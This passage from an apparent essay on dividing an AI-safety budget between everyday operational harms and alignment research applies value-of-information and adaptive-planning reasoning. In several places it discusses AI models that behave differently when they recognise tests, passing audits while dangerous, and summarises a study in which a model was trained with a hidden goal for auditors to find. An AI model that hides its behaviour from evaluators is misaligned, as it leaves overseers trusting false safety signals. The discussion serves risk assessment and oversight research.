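If the ability doubles every six months, and the funder needs a year to decide and two more to hire people and get results, the ability will double six times before the response takes effect, so the trigger must be set at 1/64 of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every four months, it will double nine times, and the trigger must be set at 1/512. By comparison, the Thames planners had to allow for a rise in water level of 11 centimetres at the recent rate.

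AI systems may already be past such a low trigger, in which case the funder should stop waiting for a signal and move the money. If they are not, the funder might cut the delay from three years to one by holding a reserve, approving grants in advance and having teams ready to expand. With a six-month doubling time, the trigger would then be at a quarter of the dangerous level, where a warning is less likely to be a false alarm.

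### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI developers already have triggers of a kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and describe the stronger safeguards that a model with those capabilities should have. The first version of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in the effective computing power used for training. It aimed to set the warning level at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model would not cross from safe to dangerous between two tests.

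That margin resembles a lead time, but it was designed around the interval between tests. If computing power grew fourfold a year, a sixfold margin would last about 15 months. That may be enough time to tighten security or block certain requests, but probably not to solve a research problem that nobody had been funding.

The thresholds also differ from a budget trigger in that they mostly govern what a developer must do before it trains or releases a more capable model, and offer little guidance on how it should divide its spending. Their tests measure what a model can do, which helps in estimating the size of the danger but not in judging whether alignment research works. A funder could still use the thresholds as signals, since the tests already exist.

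A funder would do better to let an outside evaluator judge whether a signal has occurred, and to commit the money beforehand. The Environment Agency changes the dates in its plan but not the threshold heights, whereas a developer that writes its own framework can change both the timetable and the thresholds. People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR's review of Anthropic's July 2026 models showed.

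### Where AI differs from water

Engineers know the height at which water comes over a wall, so they can use gauge readings to estimate when water will reach it, but nobody can convert an audit result into a value of p. The triggers in the example are judgements that the funder makes in advance, not based on a physical limit. They are still useful because trustees who agree beforehand on what would change their minds will find it harder to explain away the evidence when it arrives.

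Unlike the sea, a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A signal could therefore be reassuring while the danger was growing. Unannounced audits and several unrelated signals would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Flood defences affect where people build. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the number of homes in the Thames plan's area grew by 17% and their total value by 61%. London would have grown anyway, but reliable defences make it easier to build on low ground, which increases the damage a failure would do. Safety spending could have a similar effect if it persuades companies to give AI systems more responsibility than they otherwise would.

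A five-year review suits a sea that rises a few millimetres a year, but several generations of AI models may appear between annual budgets. A funder could meet every quarter and let a small committee release the reserve. That would be fast enough for most operational failures, because new counts arrive constantly and many remedies work within months. It would not help with a catastrophe that developed faster than researchers could produce a remedy.

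The Environment Agency (2011) advised flood planners that adaptive plans suit risks that someone can be made responsible for tracking, with interventions chosen in advance. Where repeated interventions are impossible, or extra protection is cheaper to build in at the start, it said a single precautionary step may be the only feasible or best option. Misalignment catastrophe fits the second case better. A funder who can't shorten the lead time should therefore raise the alignment minimum now instead of holding the money back for a signal. In the example, each extra $10 million for alignment adds at most $30 million a year in operational harm, even if the research proves useless.

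The best argument for holding back is that research on today's models may not apply to the ones that turn out to be dangerous. The Thames planners similarly worried about building the wrong barrier, and spent their early money on things that every later option would need. For alignment, those are probably trained people and testing methods that researchers can adapt to new models.

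## Deciding how much to spend on finding out

A funder can pay for a study rather than only wait for evidence to turn up. Studies are a third use of the budget, alongside operational and alignment spending. A study reduces harm only if it leads the funder to spend the rest of the money better. The *value of information* is how much better a funder can expect its decision to be if it learns something first.

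*Perfect information* removes all doubt about a quantity, while *imperfect information* reduces the doubt but can mislead. No study could reveal p exactly, but the value of perfect information about p is easy to calculate, and no real study of p can be worth more than that.

### What a study of p is worth

Suppose the funder in the example budget thinks p is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1%. Each $1 million of alignment spending averts $0.5 million of harm if p is 0.05% and $10 million if p is 1%, an average of $5.25 million. Each $1 million of operational spending averts $3 million either way. A funder who maximises expected value therefore puts all $100 million into alignment and averts an expected $525 million of harm.

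Now suppose a study would reveal p first. If p were 0.05%, the funder would switch to operations and avert $3 for each dollar spent. If p were 1%, it would stay with alignment and avert $10. The average rises from $5.25 to $6.50 per dollar. The study's cost, c million dollars, comes out of the same budget, so the funder breaks even when

6.5 × (100 − c) = 525, which gives c = 19.2.

A perfect study is therefore worth up to $19.2 million, all of it from the case in which the funder changes its mind. If p is 1%, the funder pays for the study and then does what it would have done anyway.

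Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever value of p is true. After a "high" result, alignment averts an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 8.1 dollars per dollar. After a "low" result it averts 2.4, so the funder switches to operations and averts 3. The two results are equally likely, so the funder averts an average of 5.55 dollars per dollar, and the test is worth up to $5.4 million.

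A test that was right 70% of the time would improve the funder's estimate of p but have no decision value. After a "low" result, alignment would still avert $3.35 per dollar, so the funder would leave its money there. A study has decision value only if at least one possible result would change the allocation, which in this example requires a test that is right more than about 74% of the time.

These values also depend on the funder's starting belief about p.

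| Chance that p is 1% and not 0.05% | Best choice without a study | Most a perfect study is worth | Most an 80% accurate test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Operations | $18.9 million | $3.5 million |
| 25% | Operations | $36.8 million | $25.5 million |
| 50% | Alignment | $19.2 million | $5.4 million |
| 90% | Alignment | $2.7 million | $0 |

Studies are worth most when the choice is close. This also holds if p could lie anywhere from 0.01% to 2%. Knowing p exactly is worth up to $27 million under the log-uniform spread, where alignment is barely favoured, but only about $2 million under the uniform spread, where it is strongly favoured. People who disagree about p will therefore disagree about how much to spend investigating it.

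Diminishing returns make weak evidence more useful, because every result then changes how the money should be divided. With square-root returns and even odds, the 70% test is worth about $2.6 million, while the value of a perfect study hardly changes.

The funder might do better to study whether alignment research works. If it knows that p is 1%, but the research is equally likely to have its assumed effect or none, finding out which is worth up to $23.1 million, although tests of models' behaviour could answer only part of that question.

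### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which could badly damage or destroy civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing such a catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, so Barrett avoided choosing one. Instead, he scored each option by how much it lowers the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. Research is worth funding up to the point where its cost cancels out the improvement it makes to that score.

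Barrett illustrates his method by comparing two programmes. Tracking asteroids and deflecting dangerous ones would cost $7.5 billion but would work only on objects that telescopes can see in time. Storing a year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion but could also help people survive the impact of a dark comet or a nuclear war. He took his probabilities loosely from the literature and meant the results only to show the method.

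| | Nuclear war counted | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual probability per $1 billion, asteroid programme | 4 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million |
| Fall in annual probability per $1 billion, food stockpile | 10 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |
| Chance that the stockpile is the better buy | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect research | $2 billion | $400 million |

Which programme looks better depends on which dangers the analyst counts. An AI funder could misjudge a monitoring programme by considering only misalignment.

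The $400 million is surprisingly high, given that research would change the choice only once in a thousand times. This is probably because the stockpile costs 240 times as much as the asteroid programme, so the gain is very large in the rare cases where the stockpile is the better choice. Barrett assumes that money is no constraint. A funder with a fixed $7.5 billion could not switch to a $1.8 trillion programme, so the research would be worth far less to that funder.

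Barrett also notes that his formula can give research a positive value even when it doesn't change which option is best. Under the standard rule used in the example budget, such research is worth nothing, because the funder would have made the same choice without it. The standard rule is the safer guide for a fixed budget. Barrett's framework leaves out timing, which matters a great deal for AI.

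Seth Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) with Barrett. In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, he says analysts should generally avoid detailed work that no decision needs, and should begin with a small study that shows whether a larger one is worth doing. Calculating the value of information is extra work, so he thinks people must often rely on judgement.

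### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Anthropic's risk report splits a possible disaster into parts and gives most of them verbal ratings. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, engineers estimate a probability for each part and combine the results. They use fault trees to trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees to follow one failure forward through each safety system that might stop it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use both on a large scale.

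*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the risks in bands on a report card. They record their assumptions, but the bands still depend on their judgement.

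*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine the limits of such methods. The traditional version assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, although a system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. This can make the results look more precise than they are, because errors that would really occur together appear to cancel out.

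Misuse of AI in cyberattacks is among the easier risks to model because criminals already attack companies and leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage done. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine experts estimated how these quantities would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult security tasks.

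The experts followed a procedure set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each made private estimates with written reasons, discussed the disagreements with the group and estimated again, with no pressure to agree. One risk model required 50 estimates from each person, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate five experts, and relied on it for the AI estimates in the other scenarios.

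The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

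They publish the numbers anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suspects that asking experts directly for the total risk would be more accurate than building it up from many small estimates. That may be right, but a funder could not tell from a single total which disagreement is worth paying to resolve.

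Estimates of biological risk vary just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The survey also covered remedies, which few studies do. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

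GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only epidemics caused by lone attackers. It combines historical cases with expert judgement to convert test results into an annual risk. If AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI values the extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year. An evaluation that showed whether AI had reached that level could therefore be worth a great deal if governments would act on the result.

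### How far one experiment moved opinion

A value-of-information calculation requires a forecast of how people would respond to each possible result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected such forecasts for a real experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All of them had internet access, and some also had AI models from mid-2025.

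The median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Before seeing these results, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

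So a careful trial with a surprising result moved the median by a tenth of a percentage point. In the example budget, a fall in p from 0.3% to 0.2% would move all the money to operations. For a funder whose break-even point was 0.05% or 1%, the same fall would not change the allocation.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would conclude from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and the internet group stayed at 5%, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. But the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed in 2026. A funder that trusts this forecast and would change its plans only if the risk passed 0.5% should therefore pay little for a repeat. But there is good reason to doubt the forecast, because forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory and underestimated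 how soon it would match virologists on a test.

For the largest AI catastrophes, it may be better to research the pace of AI progress than p. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Researchers can measure progress as it happens, so a funder could learn fairly soon which estimate to use, though both are opinions.

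Direct evidence is harder to convert into a probability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of models' motives, capabilities and evasion of monitoring into a score that can rank models but is not a probability. Engineers can check a flood model against floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the outcomes that would validate an AI risk model defeats the model's purpose.

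Unvalidated models can still help with some decisions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models may disagree about the damage but agree on which remedy works best. That would help a funder choose among alignment projects, but it would not help much in dividing money between alignment and operations. The $3 million return on operational spending is an absolute figure, and the funder needs an absolute figure for alignment to compare it with. Many models also leave out some routes to disaster, so their results are closer to a minimum than a best estimate. If a credible minimum for p were above 0.3%, the example funder could choose alignment without further study.

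A funder can therefore stop well short of a full analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a series of levels of analysis devised by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. The first level only identifies the worst case, while the fifth gives a family of curves showing the probability of each severity of harm and how confident the analysts are in that probability. Each level costs more than the one before, so the funder should move to the next only if it could plausibly change the budget.

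### When learning first is a mistake

All the values calculated for the example assume that the answer arrives before the funder has to spend anything. If harm is spread evenly over the year and money held back averts none of it, waiting ten weeks for the answer would cancel the whole benefit of a perfect study, even if the study were free. Waiting 20 days would cancel the whole benefit of the 80% accurate test.

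The funder can avoid most of this loss by starting work immediately while it studies p. If it spends half the budget on alignment during a six-month study, it can still use a perfect answer to redirect the other half. The study is then worth up to $9.6 million, half its earlier value.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area, which is irreversible, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. Suppose a dam would be worth $60 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to prove worth $20 million or $90 million. The valley's average value is $55 million, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner who waits to learn the valley's value can build if it is $20 million and preserve the valley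 if it is $90 million, for an average of $75 million. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than $15 million.

Arrow and Fisher showed that this advantage exists even for a planner who does not mind risk. Economists call it *option value*, or more exactly quasi-option value, because it comes from keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often.

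Once an AI company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall every copy. Testing for another month keeps open the option of never publishing them, so option value and prevention are both reasons to wait.

The funder's position is less clear because two kinds of irreversibility conflict. The funder can't recover money spent on useless research, which favours waiting, but nobody can undo a catastrophe, which favours acting early. Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) describes the same conflict in climate policy. A country can't easily recover its investment in equipment for cutting emissions or remove carbon dioxide from the air once it has been emitted.

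Whether to wait for an answer depends on how much harm early spending would prevent. Suppose money spent on either side of the example budget keeps averting harm at a constant yearly rate until a fixed date H years away. Spending now averts an expected 5.25 × H dollars of harm per dollar spent. Waiting a year for a free and perfect answer averts 6.5 × (H − 1), so waiting is better only if H is more than 5.2 years. For the 80% accurate test, H would have to be more than 18.5 years. If dangerous systems might arrive within five years, the example funder should start spending before it has the answer.

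The size of the catastrophe alone does not settle the question, because the budget changes p so little. If p is 1%, a year's delay adds one in 10,000 to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. That is large compared with the budget, but most of the year's danger would have existed without the delay.

A study can also do harm if it misses the danger. Suppose the funder believes a test is perfect, but dangerous models recognise it and pass half the time. If p is 0.05%, the test gives the right answer. If p is 1%, half the time the funder sees a reassuring result and moves everything to operations. The average return across both cases is $4.75 per dollar, compared with $5.25 without the test. The funder loses $50 million in expected benefits even if the test is free.

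A funder who knew about the problem would ignore the reassuring result. Even if a test never gives false alarms, a pass justifies moving money out of alignment only if the test misses the danger less than about 36% of the time. It is therefore worth paying to measure a test's miss rate before relying on it.

Researchers can do this by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams of auditors without telling them the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. One miss in four is below the 36% limit, but with so few teams the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arose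 by accident.

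## Checking the allocation for institutional bias

A funder can choose a split by any of these methods and still drift away from it, because managers renew programmes one at a time and base each renewal partly on the results staff can report. Suppose a funder starts with half of its $100 million in alignment, then moves $10 million a year to operational projects because they have better results to report. After three years, alignment has $20 million. With square-root returns, the first split implied a p of 0.3%, and the new one implies 0.15%. If nobody can name evidence that justified halving p, the budget moved for some other reason.

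Recalculating the implied p every year is an easy way to notice drift. It doesn't show which budget was right, since the first split may have been the biased one.

### Numbers beside words

Measured harms attract money partly because people give extra weight to whatever comes with a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants considered options that were better in one respect and worse in another, and the researchers randomly chose which quality to give as a number and which to give in words or pictures. In one experiment, participants chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay.

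| How participants saw the two qualities | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing as a number | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying as a number | 21.8% |

Everyone had a key that translated the words into numbers ("almost certain" meant 95%), so the four groups had the same information. In another experiment, participants hired someone to play a trivia game and earned money for each correct answer. They earned 6% less when the less useful of two test scores was the one given as a number.

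A briefing paper that lists "$3 million averted per $1 million" for operations and "potentially very large" benefits for alignment would therefore probably lead trustees to favour operations. Giving the operational figure as a range wouldn't help much, because the bias persisted in an experiment that used price ranges. Describing both benefits in figures, or both in words, should remove most of the bias. It can also favour alignment, if an adviser offers a bold figure for p and describes everyday failures only through anecdotes.

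The participants were mostly online volunteers making a single choice, and a committee that argues for a week may do better. The experiments also gave people equally good information in both forms. But a real funder has better evidence for the operational figure than for the alignment one, so some preference for the measured side is reasonable.

### Disasters that hold attention

Alignment programmes can have the opposite problem. A quiet year may mean that the research worked or that there was little danger, and a programme can claim credit either way. If a model misbehaves, the programme can ask for more money. Vivid descriptions may help its case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms makes speculative minds easier to picture, though the review adds that researchers still have to establish how much this matters. Vividness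 may also help explain terrorism's dominance of the US national planning scenarios.

Public spending, however, mostly shows neglect. US federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, according to *Ready When the Big One Comes?*. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, political scientists quoted in *Lesson‐Drawing from New Zealand and Covid‐19*, call voters "myopic" for being unwilling to pay before a disaster occurs. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, describes similar neglect in federal agencies. As of 2022, no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI.

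So governments seem to spend money on disasters mainly after they happen. The thirtyfold gap doesn't show what the right ratio would be, because even a well-prepared country has to pay for relief. The gap is also weak evidence about philanthropists, who don't have to win elections and can fund whatever alarms them. They can guard against that bias by asking each alignment programme, before awarding it a grant, to name a result that would justify cutting its budget.

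### When uncertainty counts on one side only

An organisation can also reach its conclusion first and adjust the analysis to fit. In the example budget, the upper limit on p, the info-gap requirement and the tolerable regret can each change the answer. Outsiders can rarely prove that someone chose one of these figures to get a particular result, but they can check whether the organisation treats uncertainty the same way on both sides of the allocation.

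The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in its economic analysis for a new rule on combustion turbines, released on 12 January 2026. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". The rule weakened limits on pollution from power plant turbines, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

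The EPA continued to count companies' compliance costs. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the analysis had six lines on the uncertainty in those costs, in which the EPA conceded that they "may be overestimates". When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it opened its press release with the benefits of up to 4,500 premature deaths prevented and up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

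The economists at Resources for the Future are defending their own field's methods, but anyone can see the uneven treatment without relying on their judgement. The EPA is right that a single figure can mislead, but the obvious remedy is to publish a range, as the agency had done for decades. Leaving a benefit out of the total has the same effect as valuing it at zero. A funder that did this in the example would be assuming that alignment spending achieves nothing. Uncertainty about the return doesn't justify that assumption, because the evidence puts the return between $0.1 million and $20 million per million dollars spent, a range that excludes zero.

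### American guidance on harms nobody can quantify

Federal agencies analyse the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. Under the 2003 version, an agency facing very large scientific uncertainty may present several scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. It should include any information that helps readers judge which scenario is most plausible, and consider doing more research before making the rule.

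The budget office issued a new version in November 2023. Little more than a year later, the White House (2025) ordered the office, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, which agencies now use again. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called this "the right thing to do", according to E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. An older order that requires benefits to justify costs is still in effect, but the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that newer policies, such as requiring agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one, have substantially changed how that order works.

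The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, criticises the 2003 text for not helping agencies build scenarios or decide what to do with them. He proposes borrowing wording from the rules on environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know, and adding specific decision methods. He likes one of these, the weighted mix of best and worst cases, because it guards against losing a large benefit as well as against disaster. In the example budget, though, that method gave no weight to the case in which alignment money does the most good.

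Phillips-Robins would have agencies estimate the probabilities anyway. He calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking because every decision implies some probability. He accepts that calculations involving tiny probabilities and enormous losses are unreliable, so he would require a written justification alongside the numbers. He also proposes that agencies keep a register of catastrophic risks, report on them every year, and stop dismissing a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

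Under either proposal, an official could still pick a convenient weight or probability, but would have to publish it, and critics could then recalculate the result with a different one. The 2003 text lets an agency list a catastrophe among its scenarios and then give it no weight in the decision.

### Comparing reasonable worst cases

Some governments plot different kinds of risk on one chart. Britain's National Risk Register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. *Science and policy in extremis* explains that the scenario is reasonable if experts consider it a serious possibility, and worst-case if it is at the pessimistic end of those possibilities. The 2023 register rated each scenario's impact and likelihood, so readers could compare a pandemic with a failure of the electricity grid.

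A register makes it harder for an organisation to forget a danger that has no recent victims, but it is less useful for dividing money between dangers. The 2023 register used five bands for likelihood, and assessed most accidents and natural hazards over five years. Over that period, the example's range for p becomes roughly 0.05% to 9.6%, which spans four of the five bands. The break-even point becomes about 1.5%, which falls inside the 1% to 5% band. Even if experts agreed that p was in that band, a funder would not know whether it was above or below the break-even point.

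The choice of worst case can also steer a decision. In late February and early March 2020, the worst case that the British government's scientific advisers were trying to prevent was a disastrous second wave of COVID-19 in autumn, caused by excessive restrictions in spring. This counted in favour of milder restrictions at first. Likewise, a safety funder would hold back from alignment if its only worst case was a wasted budget, and would neglect everyday failures if its only worst case was an AI takeover. The funder should write down at least one worst case for each side.

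*High impact low probability events* notes that public registers may not explain their methods in detail. The review also says that registers can help people plan for consequences that many disasters share, even without precise probabilities. *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks* recommended a national risk assessment for the United States in 2017, but warned that no decision should rest on it alone because data on rare events are often missing.

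### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about the threat to humanity differed from those of the control group.

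| Rating | First result | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 in Study 1 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

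The correction accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it did not appear again in the larger study. In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care less about bias or misinformation.

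The experiments are much weaker evidence about budgets. The participants were members of the public who answered soon after reading. They could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas funders must divide their money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

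In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at what institutions did and found the distraction claim largely unsupported. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. AI ethics organisations also continued to receive funding. However, a handful of laws can't show what would have happened without warnings about extinction, and one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to prevent extinction.

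Whether alignment crowds out operational work depends on where the alignment money would otherwise have gone. If the example funder takes it from operations, more everyday harm goes unprevented, but if a donor gives alignment $1 million that would otherwise have bought malaria nets, AI operations lose nothing. To measure crowding out, researchers would need to track institutions' operational spending before and after their alignment budgets grew, and compare it with operational spending at similar institutions whose alignment budgets stayed the same. Published budgets seldom separate the two kinds of spending, so nobody can do this well at present.

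### Spending that serves both ends

Some projects may reduce both everyday failures and the chance of catastrophe. Robustness research aims to keep AI systems working properly when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. A driverless car needs this in heavy rain, and a safety monitor needs it when another AI system tries to fool it. Incident reporting can also help with both. If companies had to report serious failures and how much their systems were used, regulators would get the denominators that incident databases lack, and reports of models evading controls would help funders judge p.

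*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and concluded that a strict division between near-term and long-term problems may oversimplify the field. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and ideas such as robustness to deliberate attack were relevant to both present and future systems. The review searched for papers in November 2023 and largely left out online forums, where researchers discuss much of the work on catastrophic risk, so it probably understates that work. Research on a topic relevant to both present and future systems also doesn't necessarily help with both. For example, a method that helps a classifier cope with blurred photographs might have no effect on p.

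Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the division. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians treat as experts, so a definition limited to catastrophe shuts some researchers out. They also reject defining AI safety as a branch of engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on alignment and many proposals for governing AI. Both criticisms are persuasive reasons to let every project compete. But a single category lets a laboratory publish one large "safety" figure that consists mostly of customer support. A funder can avoid this by keeping one budget and estimating both the everyday harm each project averts and the change it makes to p.

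Suppose operational spending in the example also has a fifth of alignment spending's effect on p. Each $1 million then averts $3 million of everyday harm plus a fifth of 1,000 × p million dollars. The two uses of money are equal when

1,000 × p = 3 + 200 × p, which gives p = 3/800, or 0.375%.

More generally, if operational spending has a share s of alignment's effect on p, the break-even point is 0.3% / (1 − s).

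| Operational spending's effect on p, as a share of alignment's | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| One fifth | 0.375% |
| One half | 0.6% |
| Four fifths | 1.5% |

The change from 0.3% to 0.375% brings the value almost level with the mean of p under the log-uniform spread, which is 0.3756%. A funder using that spread had a modest preference for alignment and would now be almost indifferent. The allocation under minimax regret changes less, with the alignment budget falling from $85.4 million to $81.7 million.

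Alignment research can also reduce everyday harm. If each $1 million of it averted $1 million of such harm, and operations kept its one-fifth effect on p, break-even would fall to 0.25%. Staff on both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much their work reduces the other kind of harm. A funder should ask for separate evidence of each effect, such as fewer errors in ordinary use and less misbehaviour in audits that the project team did not design.

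### Balancing one budget or filling gaps in the total

So far the example funder has acted as if it were alone. This makes no difference if returns are constant, because other people's spending doesn't change what the next million buys. But what others have already funded matters a great deal when returns diminish.

Suppose p is 0.3%, square-root returns apply to the field's total spending, and other organisations already spend $100 million on operations and nothing on alignment. The best overall split is even, so a new funder with $100 million should put all of it into alignment. If it split its own budget evenly instead, the field would have $150 million in operations and $50 million in alignment, and would avert 3.4% less harm.

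Filling gaps works less well when several funders try it at once. Suppose there are two new funders with $100 million each.

| What the two new funders do | Operations, whole field | Alignment, whole field | Harm averted, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each divides its own budget evenly | $200 million | $100 million | 1.4% less |
| Each fills the gap without consulting the other | $100 million | $200 million | 1.4% less |
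| They agree to put $150 million into alignment between them | $150 million | $150 million | Best |

If funders don't coordinate, filling the gap does no better here than ignoring it. Funders who want to fill gaps therefore need to publish their plans, with operational and alignment spending listed separately, before they commit the money.

Funders also need to agree roughly on p. A funder who believes p is 1% wants the field to spend 92% on alignment, and one who believes it is 0.1% wants 10%. If each has $100 million and tries to move the field's total toward its preferred split, the first puts everything into alignment and the second everything into operations. The field ends up with an even split, almost exactly what it would have had if each funder had divided its own budget in the proportions it preferred.

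Some responsibilities shouldn't depend on gaps in existing effort. A company that sells an AI system should pay to fix its faults, even if a charity could do so more cheaply. Regulators have legal duties and can compel firms to report incidents, which private funders cannot do. Laboratories have access to their own unreleased models, so some alignment research can happen only there. Philanthropists have the most freedom to fill gaps, and can support work that produces nothing measurable for years. Laboratories and regulators should probably do a minimum amount of work on both measured harms and catastrophic risks, while philanthropists consider the total effort across both.

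### A checklist for someone else's allocation

1. Work out the value of p that the split implies. If it has changed since the last budget, ask what evidence changed it.
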